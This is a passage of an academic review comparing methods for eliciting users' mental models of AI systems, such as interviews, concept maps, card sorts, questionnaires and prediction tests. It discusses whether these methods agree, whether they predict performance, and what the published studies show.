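- In an omission, one answer lacks something that the other contains. She mentions attachments in the interview but leaves them out of her map.
- In a difference in detail, both answers express the same belief at different levels. She says that the filter looks at "who it's from", and her map has separate boxes for the sender's name and address.

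Only the contradiction is good evidence that the methods elicited different beliefs, and even then she may have changed her mind in between. A simple count of shared concepts doesn't distinguish between the three differences. It could even penalise the difference in detail most, because neither of the two boxes has the same label as the phrase she used in the interview.

Given these distinctions, the extra causes in the fishers' maps count little against convergence, because they were only omissions from the interviews. The 22 per cent of interview causes missing from the maps count more against it, because the fishers were told to consider every pictogram. A fisher who named a cause in the interview but left its pictogram out of his map came close to contradicting himself, unless the coders had misread him or he had misunderstood the pictogram.

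A match can also hide a contradiction. If a fisher called something the main cause in the interview but gave it the thinnest arrow in the map, the researchers would still count it as a match, because they left the strength of links out of the analysis. They did so because few fishers had mentioned strength in the interviews.

Researchers often take omissions as evidence of ignorance. Attari, Poinsatte-Jones and Hinton (2017), in *Perceptions of water systems*, asked 457 students to draw how water reaches a home and returns to the natural environment, and coded the drawings against a diagram informed by the views of 15 experts. They counted missing parts as gaps in understanding. Some students probably did not know about those parts, but others may have thought them too obvious to draw. Researchers could ask about each missing part afterwards, but the question might suggest something the person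 had never considered.

### Card sorts, briefs and interviews with AI users

Three studies of AI users used such methods, but none set out to test whether the methods agree. In *Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems*, Kunkel and colleagues (2021) had 170 people sort cards online to show how they thought a recommender system, which suggests items such as films or products, worked. The researchers grouped the results using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar cases. Some participants had a strictly procedural model, in which the system follows a series of steps, while others organised the cards around concepts. The models were also either technical or "humanized". These differences did not depend on which recommender system people used.

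In *Exploring Mental Models*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed Netflix users and had them think aloud. The users' models varied widely, but the same four steps underlay all of them: the system collects data, infers a profile of the user, compares profiles or items, and generates recommendations. In Kunkel and colleagues' later card sort, only some people had a procedural model, though the two studies are only loosely comparable. Perhaps people describe steps when they talk and group things by topic when they sort cards, but the two samples may also have differed. Researchers would have to give the same people both tasks to find out.

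Ngo and colleagues report that participants also expressed a great deal of uncertainty and confusion in the interviews about how Netflix makes its recommendations. Card sorts can't easily show this.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* collected both written and spoken evidence from each participant. The 16 participants were professionals with long experience of AI tools, and each planned a project that would take months. They spent 20 minutes writing a brief for an AI system and 20 minutes writing one for a human colleague, in an order that varied between participants. An interviewer then asked about their thinking. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for colleagues averaged 175.

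The researchers drew their conclusions from the briefs and interviews together, which is a good way to interpret instructions whose purpose is unclear. One participant told the AI to check in at least once a day, and explained in the interview that he assumed it would otherwise "steamroll right ahead". Others wanted check-ins partly to keep up with the AI's rapid progress. The same instruction can therefore come from a belief that the AI won't stop when it should, or that it works very fast.

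But combining the sources doesn't show whether they would have led to the same conclusions separately. The interview came after the writing and was partly about it, so participants had a reason to give answers that justified their briefs. To test agreement, one set of coders would need to infer each person's beliefs from the briefs alone, and another from the interviews alone.

The published details contain at least one apparent mismatch between an interview and a written brief. Seven participants wrote conditions for when the AI should pause or report back. Another participant wrote none, although he said in the interview that an AI facing an ambiguous request would pick one direction and "go all in on it". His brief described the components he wanted in detail, so he may have thought it left little room for ambiguity, or he may have run out of time. The brief omitted his expectation but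 did not contradict it, so a researcher who had only the brief could not have told whether he expected the AI to stop and ask.

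## Reported understanding compared with prediction and performance

Two methods can agree about a user's mental model without revealing what the user will do. Ines might say in an interview that the spam filter goes by the sender's address and draw the same rule in a diagram, but neither answer shows whether she will check her spam folder after a supplier changes its address. The evidence on whether elicited models predict behaviour (their predictive validity) is mixed, partly because many tasks don't require the knowledge researchers measured.

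### Which methods forecast performance

St-Cyr and Burns found in 2002 that people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. A person can draw every part of a system and still be unable to work out what happens when one part changes. Ines could add "wording" to her diagram of the filter without knowing whether a familiar address outweighs suspicious wording. Unreliable scores on either task could also have hidden a link between diagram quality and prediction.

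Elicited mental models predicted performance better in avionics, the electronic systems of aircraft. In *Measuring mental models*, Rowe and Cooke (1995) judged four measures of mental models, including laddering interviews and relatedness ratings, by how well they predicted performance. Three did, and two of these did so independently, meaning that each accounted for differences between people that the other did not.

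This result favours combining methods but is evidence against treating them as interchangeable. When two methods both predict performance, the second adds more if it agrees less with the first. Suppose an interview and a set of ratings each correlate with performance at 0.5, so each alone accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in performance. Together they account for 26 per cent if they correlate with each other at 0.9, and 42 per cent if they correlate at 0.2.

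Understanding should matter in troubleshooting, because structural knowledge helps most when something breaks. Cooke, Rowe and colleagues (1995), in *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge*, wanted tutoring software to diagnose gaps in students' knowledge of avionics troubleshooting and adapt its teaching to them. They identified techniques that predicted troubleshooting performance and developed a way to find meaningful patterns in students' actions. Software that could detect a false belief from such a pattern would not need to interrupt the student with questions, but researchers would first have to establish which belief goes with which pattern.

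Research on teams offers more data, though about a different property, the similarity of members' mental models. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies of 1,511 teams to see whether teams with more similar models did better on team process (activities such as planning and coordinating) and performance (how well the team met its goals). The table gives correlations corrected for unreliability, except in the last row, which comes from a single study.

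| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps and card sorts | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| Analysis of content people supplied themselves | 0.29 (1 study, uncorrected) | 0.56 (2 studies) |

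No method best predicts every outcome. Questionnaires were not related to process, but they were more strongly related to performance than relatedness ratings were. Methods that represented how knowledge is organised predicted performance about as well (0.31) as methods that did not (0.32). In the city game, however, only the network scores were associated with better results.

The differences between methods are also less certain than they look. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that ratings were more strongly linked to process than maps and card sorts were, because the confidence intervals did not overlap. But their interval for ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, and a width of zero can't reflect the uncertainty in six studies with 271 teams. A conventional calculation from the uncorrected correlations gives about 0.12 to 0.35 for ratings and 0.02 to 0.29 for maps and card sorts, so the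 intervals overlap for most of their length. The figure of 0.56 comes from only 47 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods until more studies are available.

They also left out studies that measured only how accurate people's models were. A team whose members share a false belief about a system would count as having highly similar models. The results therefore give little guidance on which method best shows whether a single user understands an AI system.

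### Understanding an AI system and using it well

In two experiments, fourteen years apart, researchers taught one group of people how to use an AI system and another group both how to use it and how it worked. The earlier study, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), studied 62 people using an internet radio service that recommended music. Listeners could rate a song, tell the service that it was too mellow, or ask for more music matching a description such as "garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. Everyone then used the service on their own for five days.

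On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the options they could rule out, which served as a measure of confidence:

soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness is scored as 1 or −1, and confidence from 1 to 4. Someone who is always certain scores 24 if every answer is right and −24 if every answer is wrong.

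People who had the longer tutorial scored higher on both days, and neither group's average score changed significantly. But the other group's average confidence in their own account of the service rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost matching the longer-tutorial group's 5.3. A researcher relying on the final confidence ratings would have missed the difference in understanding between the groups.

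Sounder understanding did not lead to more satisfaction with the music. Final scores accounted for only 2 per cent of the differences in satisfaction, which could easily be chance. People whose scores rose most were somewhat more likely to say that adjusting the service had been worth the effort (this accounted for only 7 per cent of the differences), and they spent less time adjusting it. In the group with the longer tutorial, they also used the controls more (a correlation of 0.39), but there was no such link in the other group (0.01).

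Kulesza and colleagues took the difference between 0.39 and 0.01 as a sign that better understanding had improved people's adjustments, rather than the reverse. With groups of 30 and 32, however, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time, and people may have learned by using the controls. The study also had no independent measure of how well anyone adjusted the service, because only the listener can judge a personal playlist. Some people wanted music that was missing from the library, so a listener could understand the service perfectly and still dislike the result.

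*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) used a task with clearer mistakes. The researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces suggestions and how the software filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When participants asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had programmed it to put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

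The longer video improved people's answers to questions about how the assistant worked. But the two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and raters found their letters equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone. The group that watched the longer video made more errors per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters.

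Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have led people to trust it too much. This is plausible, but the study is small, and a pilot with eight people showed the reverse pattern. In the pilot, faulty suggestions made up 11 per cent of those accepted by people who had the structural description and 22 per cent of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 10 of the 24 people in the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 16 of 24 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they do not report checking whether it explained the total number of errors in the letters.

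The extra knowledge was also of little use for the task, since people spot grammatical mistakes by knowing English. It may even have misled them. The longer video covered the filtering of suggestions, which gave people who learned about it some reason to expect suggestions without mistakes, but the video's list of topics doesn't include the deliberate errors. A test of structural understanding can be valid and still fail to predict performance on a task like this.

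Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were also incomplete. All of them noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. In interviews, some said they avoided those suggestions or corrected them afterwards. Nobody described leaving a mistake in, although the researchers' data suggest that some people did. They may have been embarrassed to mention it, or they may have overlooked those particular mistakes, in which case interviews could not have revealed them.

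### When first impressions help one measure and hurt another

Measures of performance and understanding can even give opposite results. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, gave students an AI tool that searched 30 cooking videos for particular actions and objects. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed nine rules, such as a rule on how often they could use pineapples. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples, and the ninth was an attention check. Some students began with the tool's strengths and others with its weaknesses, and about half of each group saw explanations of its answers. The researchers analysed the results of 110 students.

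Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than students who saw its strengths first. But compared with that group, they afterwards underestimated how accurately the tool recognised the things it was good at. The groups' estimates for the things it was bad at did not differ significantly. Both effects were small, each accounting for roughly 6 per cent of the differences between students.

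The students who saw the tool's weaknesses first did better at the task, but their estimates of its strengths suggest that they had the worse mental model. A researcher who measured understanding by task success would have concluded the opposite. Caution probably improves performance at this task whether or not it is based on understanding. Someone who distrusts the tool and watches the videos will judge the rules well without learning much about what the tool can do. Nourani and colleagues did not test whether the individual students with the best estimates made the most mistakes, so this is a finding about groups.

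### What a prediction test measures

Prediction tests seem to avoid this problem, because their questions are about the system itself. Nourani and colleagues also asked students to predict whether the tool would match each of 12 video frames to a given search. The students got about 60 per cent right with or without explanations, and the order in which they had seen the tool's strengths and weaknesses made no significant difference. Explanations made them more confident, however.

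Nourani and colleagues call this barely better than guessing. With 110 students, the average is clearly above 50 per cent, but the test may have been too short to tell one student from another. Suppose every student had the same 60 per cent chance of getting each question right. Luck alone would then spread their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 12), or 14 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13 points with explanations and 15 without. Most of the differences between students could therefore have been luck, and scores like that can't correlate with an interview or a diagram, however good it is. (If some questions were much harder than others, luck would explain somewhat less.)

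One way to get more information from each question is to record how wrong a prediction was. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, tested a scoring method that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed in 2024. Their 69 participants made 17 predictions about an agent playing an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The agent gave every possible move a score, its estimated percentage chance of winning minus its estimated percentage chance of losing. The researchers then calculated:

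prediction error = | agent's score for its own move − agent's score for the predicted move |

If the agent makes a move it scores at 40, a participant who predicted a move it scores at 38 has an error of 2, and one who predicted a move it scores at −50 has an error of 90. Right-or-wrong scoring counts both predictions as equally wrong. It also becomes less informative as the number of possible moves grows, because almost all predictions are then wrong.

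Hamid and colleagues compared an original set of explanations with a revised one. Their graphs showed a noticeable difference between the two on only one of the 17 predictions with right-or-wrong scoring, but on six with the finer scoring. These differences were visible in the graphs, not established by a statistical test for each prediction, but they led the researchers to something they would otherwise have missed.

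The revised explanations listed the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its last turn. More than a third of the people who saw this list commented that it was useful. It gave them a shortcut for predicting the agent's moves but didn't show how the agent chose them. On three of the six predictions, the game continued much as before, and predicting a move from the list usually worked well. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list out of date. On these, people who had seen the list wrongly predicted a listed move significantly more often than people who had not.

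The finer scoring also has a weakness, because a small prediction error may reflect knowledge of the game rather than of the agent. People who play the game well tend to predict good moves, and a competent agent usually makes them. Only moves that a good player would not make can distinguish the two kinds of knowledge.

How accurately people predict an AI's decisions may not show how well they make decisions with its help. In 2020, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. People used explanations to predict an AI's decisions in one experiment and made the decisions themselves with its help in another. The results of the first experiment did not predict the results of the second, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided.

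A person who can predict an AI's answer also has to know when that answer is wrong to make a good decision. Ines may correctly predict that her filter will deliver a message from a supplier's address but still have to work out whether the message is a fraud. Buçinca and colleagues compared the results of whole experiments, so their comparison does not rule out that, within one group, the people who predict best also decide best.

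Self-reports and other evidence also conflict in research on whether people attribute mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, to robots. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies in 2022 and found conflicting results that stemmed from different sources of evidence, including self-reports and non-verbal data such as behaviour and brain activity. For example, someone might deny in a questionnaire that a robot wants anything, but follow its gaze as if it were looking for something. The non-verbal evidence is not necessarily more accurate, because people's attention also follows an arrow on a screen, and this isn't taken as evidence that they attribute intentions to the arrow.

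### When performance could replace elicitation

Performance is often easier to record than a mental model, so it would help researchers if they could use performance to measure the mental model. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this might work once the two have been found to correspond in a small group. This fits their wider hypothesis that good, satisfying explanations enable users to develop a good mental model, which in turn enables them to trust the AI appropriately and perform well with it. The studies of the kitchen tool and the writing assistant are counterexamples to the last step, as are Berry and Broadbent's experiments, in which people who controlled a system better tended to explain it worse.

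A group of 10 to 12 people is also too small to establish that mental model scores correspond to performance. If the two correlate at 0.60 among 12 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be almost zero or very strong.

Suppose that a larger study confirms the 0.60. A company then redesigns its explanations, and users perform better. It would be natural to infer that they also understand the system better, but this does not follow. Let a be the correlation between understanding and performance, and b the correlation between having the new explanations and performance. The correlation between having the new explanations and understanding can lie anywhere in this range:

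ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the correlation can be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. The redesign could have greatly improved understanding, or it could have made understanding worse while helping performance some other way, such as by making users more cautious. The correlation must be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. With b at 0.5, a would have to exceed 0.87, far higher than any correlation between mental models and performance in the studies above.

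Another reason for caution is that Ines can use surface patterns to predict what happens to ordinary messages, despite her false belief about the filter. If the rule she has in mind and the filter's actual rule give different results for 3 in every 100 messages she receives, she has a 54 per cent chance of getting every answer right on a test of 20 ordinary messages (0.97^20). She would get none right if the researcher picked 20 messages for which the two rules give different results.

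A good test of performance therefore needs cases in which people with false beliefs would act differently from people with true ones. To choose those cases, researchers need to know which false beliefs users are likely to hold, and the obvious way to find out is to interview some users or have them explain their predictions. Performance tests can replace elicitation for later users only after this initial elicitation.

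Using performance in place of a measure of understanding is most reasonable when the system, the task and the kind of user stay the same, as they might for technicians who maintain one type of equipment. Success must also depend mainly on understanding. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who accepts every answer will also be right 90 per cent of the time, without needing a mental model. AI products also change often. A spam filter keeps learning, and a company may replace the model behind a chatbot without changing how the chatbot looks. After such a change, researchers would have to check whether performance still indicates understanding.

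A company that only wants users to make fewer mistakes can measure mistakes directly, without treating performance as a proxy for understanding. Performance is less useful for working out how to prevent mistakes, because the same mistake can have different causes. One programmer may expose a password because they believe that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, while another may know that it can but have forgotten that the password was there. A clearer notice about which files the agent can read would help only the first programmer.

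## Reviews of how studies of AI users choose their methods

A designer who wants to combine findings from several studies of AI users needs to know how much each finding depends on the method. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They recorded how each study defined and elicited mental models, and what kind of mental model the method presupposed. They then examined how these choices were related and varied between types of AI system.

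A review like this can show which methods researchers use and for which systems. It can also count the studies that used two methods with the same people and reported how well the results matched. But it can't show whether methods agree if the studies it covers didn't test this. For example, studies that only interviewed people, however many there are, contain no evidence of what those people would have drawn in a diagram.

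### When the method depends on the system

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that the choice of method depended more on the system's characteristics and each research community's customs than on theory. This was especially true in studies of predictive and explainable AI, self-driving cars, and cars with driver assistance.

Researchers can have good practical reasons to choose a method that suits the system. A model that estimates credit risk gives a definite output for each borrower, so people's predictions are easy to score. A chatbot can answer the same request in many acceptable ways, so a researcher would have to decide which predictions count as correct. Using a field's customary method also makes new results easier to compare with older ones.

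The difficulty comes when someone compares results across fields. Suppose that every study of loan models uses a prediction test, on which users average 40 out of 100, and every study of driver assistance uses a questionnaire, on which drivers average 70. In the simplest case, each score is the sum of how well people understand the system and how easy the method is:

loan users' understanding + ease of prediction test = 40

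drivers' understanding + ease of questionnaire = 70

The drivers' lead of 30 points could reflect better understanding, an easier method or some of each. More studies of the same two kinds would make the averages more precise, but they would not help to divide up the 30 points. A single study that gave drivers both methods would. If drivers scored 70 on the questionnaire and 50 on a prediction test, the method would account for 20 points and understanding for 10. (This assumes that the questionnaire is easier by the same amount for both systems, which may well be false.)

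It is harder to tell why researchers chose their methods. People who study driver assistance presumably read and review each other's work, so the system's influence on their choice of method is hard to separate from the community's. Some researchers may also have had a theoretical reason they did not report.

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy derived nine practical guidelines from the review, meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and to make studies easier to compare. If researchers explained their choices, readers could see when two studies had measured different things, but they still wouldn't know how a driver who did well on a questionnaire would have done on a prediction test.

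### One system or a whole class of systems

The 88 studies also differed in their goals. Some researchers wanted to evaluate people's understanding of a particular system, while others wanted to uncover lay theories, the everyday explanations people have for a whole class of systems. Kulesza and colleagues' test of listeners' knowledge of one radio service was an evaluation. Kunkel and colleagues' card sort, in which people described various kinds of recommender systems, is closer to a study of lay theories.

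A belief about a class of systems can be true of some and false of others. If Ines says that spam filters go by the sender's address, a researcher can mark this right or wrong for her own filter but not for spam filters in general. The same person could therefore score low in one study and express a confident lay theory in another.

Studies of similar products can also differ in what they ask about. In their workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues cite two studies of voice assistants as examples of different methods. *Alexa, What's Inside of You?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2023) relied on what participants said. *"Hey Alexa, Where Are You?"* (Lee and Lee, 2022), which concerned the environments around such assistants, had people draw. If the findings differed, the reason could be the method, the participants, or the topic, since one study was about the assistant and the other about its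 surroundings.

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that some studies also made assumptions about mental models that go beyond the usual distinction between what a system does and how it works. These studies treated people's understanding as analogical (people understand the system by comparing it to something familiar) or anthropomorphic (they think of it as having human characteristics).

Such ideas are difficult to compare across methods. Suppose a user says that a coding agent is "like a keen new employee". The user might expect it to work hard, be overconfident, or ask before doing anything risky, and the agent might meet only one of these expectations. A researcher who breaks the interview into propositions has to guess which of these expectations the user meant. Relatedness ratings would miss the comparison unless the researcher had included "employee" in the list of terms to rate.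 A drawing might show a person at a desk, but the user may have drawn one because people are easier to draw than software.

### The lack of a standard

Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, reviewed 48 studies of chatbots and voice assistants published between 2000 and 2023. They searched three databases and the reference lists of the papers they found. Like Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, they found that researchers' methods were inconsistent, and added that the field has no standard way to evaluate users' mental models.

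The two reviews are not independent evidence of this, because both cover conversational agents and probably include some of the same papers. Cena and Grasso's review also ends too early to cover much research on chatbots based on large language models, which became popular only at the end of 2022.

Cena and Grasso also report that an agent's communication style, embodiment (such as having a face or body) and role influence users' mental models. Inconsistent methods cast some doubt on these findings. If researchers tended to interview people about robots but give questionnaires about text chatbots, some of the apparent influence of having a body could come from the difference in method. The evidence is better where a single study used the same method for both kinds of agent.

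Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a study of mental models. Cena and Grasso excluded work on broader topics such as user experience. Sanchez and colleagues note that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory" (an ordinary person's informal explanation) and "sensemaking" (working out what is going on). A study of folk theories might use exactly the same questions as a study of mental models, but reviewers could miss it because of its label. Any count of methods therefore depends partly on what researchers in each field call their work.

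The lack of a standard leaves researchers to write their own questions. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested people's understanding of a tool for checking whether an AI system is fair. The researchers knew of no shared guidelines for writing mental-model questionnaires, and found that existing ones varied widely in their questions and scoring. They built a new one from three types of question found in earlier studies:

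- Fact questions test whether people remember specific terms.
- Simulation questions ask people to predict what the system will do.
- Articulation questions ask for an explanation in people's own words.

A mixture covers more of what a person might understand than any one type does, but a total score can hide disagreement between the types. Suppose each type is worth 4 points. One user scores 4 for facts, 0 for predictions and 2 for the explanation, while another scores 0, 4 and 2. Both have 6 points out of 12, but the first knows the vocabulary and can't predict anything, and the second is the reverse. If researchers also published the correlations between the three parts, every such questionnaire would provide a small test of convergence at no extra cost to participants. (It would not be a perfect test, since the wording of one question can give away the answer to another.)

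*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few studies in human-computer interaction test whether a question measures the property it is meant to. Comparing methods is one of the main ways to test this, but the remark is about validity in general and does not give the number of studies that compared methods.

The healthcare review also lists the questions researchers have used and the property each is meant to measure. The list is useful for designing studies, but two questions listed under the same property may not be interchangeable. A self-rating and a prediction test could both be listed under "understanding", even though the Taiwanese teachers' ratings of their AI knowledge barely correlated with their test scores.

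### Agents that change and act on users' files

Sanchez and colleagues want their workshop to discuss the difficulty of comparing elicitations of users' mental models. They think AI agents may make comparison harder because these systems are opaque, adapt, and increasingly act for users across files, applications and the web.

Their example of the coding agent shows how complicated the background to a simple belief can be. Programmers often list files that contain passwords in .gitignore to avoid publishing the passwords with their code. The list does not stop other programs from opening the files. But some search tools skip ignored files by default, so a programmer who watches an agent search a project may never see those files in the results. The agent can still open them by name, and if its language model runs on a company's servers, it sends the contents there.

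Suppose a programmer called Lena tells an interviewer that her AI agent "doesn't touch ignored files." She could mean that the agent can't read them, that it has been instructed not to, that she has blocked access in its settings, or only that she has never seen it happen. These beliefs carry different risks. If she then draws the agent with no line to the ignored files, the drawing fits all four. The interview and the drawing would appear to agree, but neither would show whether Lena knows that her password in those files is exposed.

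A different problem with prediction tasks is that an agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice. Suppose an agent asked to fix a login error opens the ignored password file in 3 runs out of 10. Lena thinks it can't open the file, so she predicts that it won't. Her colleague Marek knows that it can but usually doesn't, so he makes the same prediction. Both are right 70 per cent of the time, so a right-or-wrong score can't distinguish Lena's false belief from Marek's true one.

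Researchers could ask for a probability instead. Lena would say 0 and Marek 0.3. A common way to score such answers is:

error = (stated probability − outcome)²

If the agent does not open the file, the outcome is scored as 0, and Lena's error is 0 and Marek's is 0.09. If the agent opens it, the outcome is scored as 1, and Lena's error is 1 and Marek's is 0.49. Over many runs, Marek does better, with an average error of 0.21 compared with Lena's 0.30. But if the researcher runs the agent only once, Lena gets the better score 7 times out of 10. With 20 runs, Marek gets the better score about 89 per cent of the time. A researcher who scores predictions against a single run could therefore find a disagreement between the predictions and the interviews that is caused by the scoring.

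The right answer can also vary between users. If Marek has blocked access to ignored files in his settings, "it can't read them" is true for him but not for Lena. A researcher who scores everyone against one expert's description would mark one of them wrongly. To score both correctly, the researcher would need to know each person's settings and agent version.

Changes to the agent affect comparisons within a study as well. Suppose Lena has an interview on Monday and a prediction test on Friday, and on Wednesday an update makes the agent ask permission before it opens an ignored file. On Friday she predicts that it will ask. Her answer differs from Monday's because she noticed the change, but the researchers would record a disagreement between methods. The results of two studies carried out six months apart could differ for the same reason, even if the product's name stayed the same.

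One solution is to record an agent's work and show every participant the same recording, as the Oregon State researchers did with replays of their strategy game. The researcher then knows what behaviour each participant is judging. But people may think differently about a stranger's project than about their own files, where they know which ones contain passwords. Researchers could also let people use their own agents and keep a log of each agent's actions, settings and version. This is closer to everyday use, but each participant would see different behaviour, and the logs could contain passwords.

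It may also be wrong to leave a participant's mistaken belief uncorrected between two methods. If Lena says in the interview that she relies on .gitignore to keep passwords from the agent, the researcher ought to warn her before she goes back to work. The diagram she draws later would then show what she learned from the warning. Studies of this belief should probably use both methods in one sitting and explain the risk at the end, even though participants are then more likely to repeat their earlier answers.

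The workshop includes an exercise in which one person elicits a partner's mental model of either a coding agent or an image generator, choosing from several methods. The organisers expect 25 to 30 people, so each system will have about seven pairs if the pairs divide evenly. The exercise should give participants plenty to discuss, but it isn't designed to test whether the methods agree. Even if every pair used two methods, seven people per system would be too few to show how closely the methods agree.
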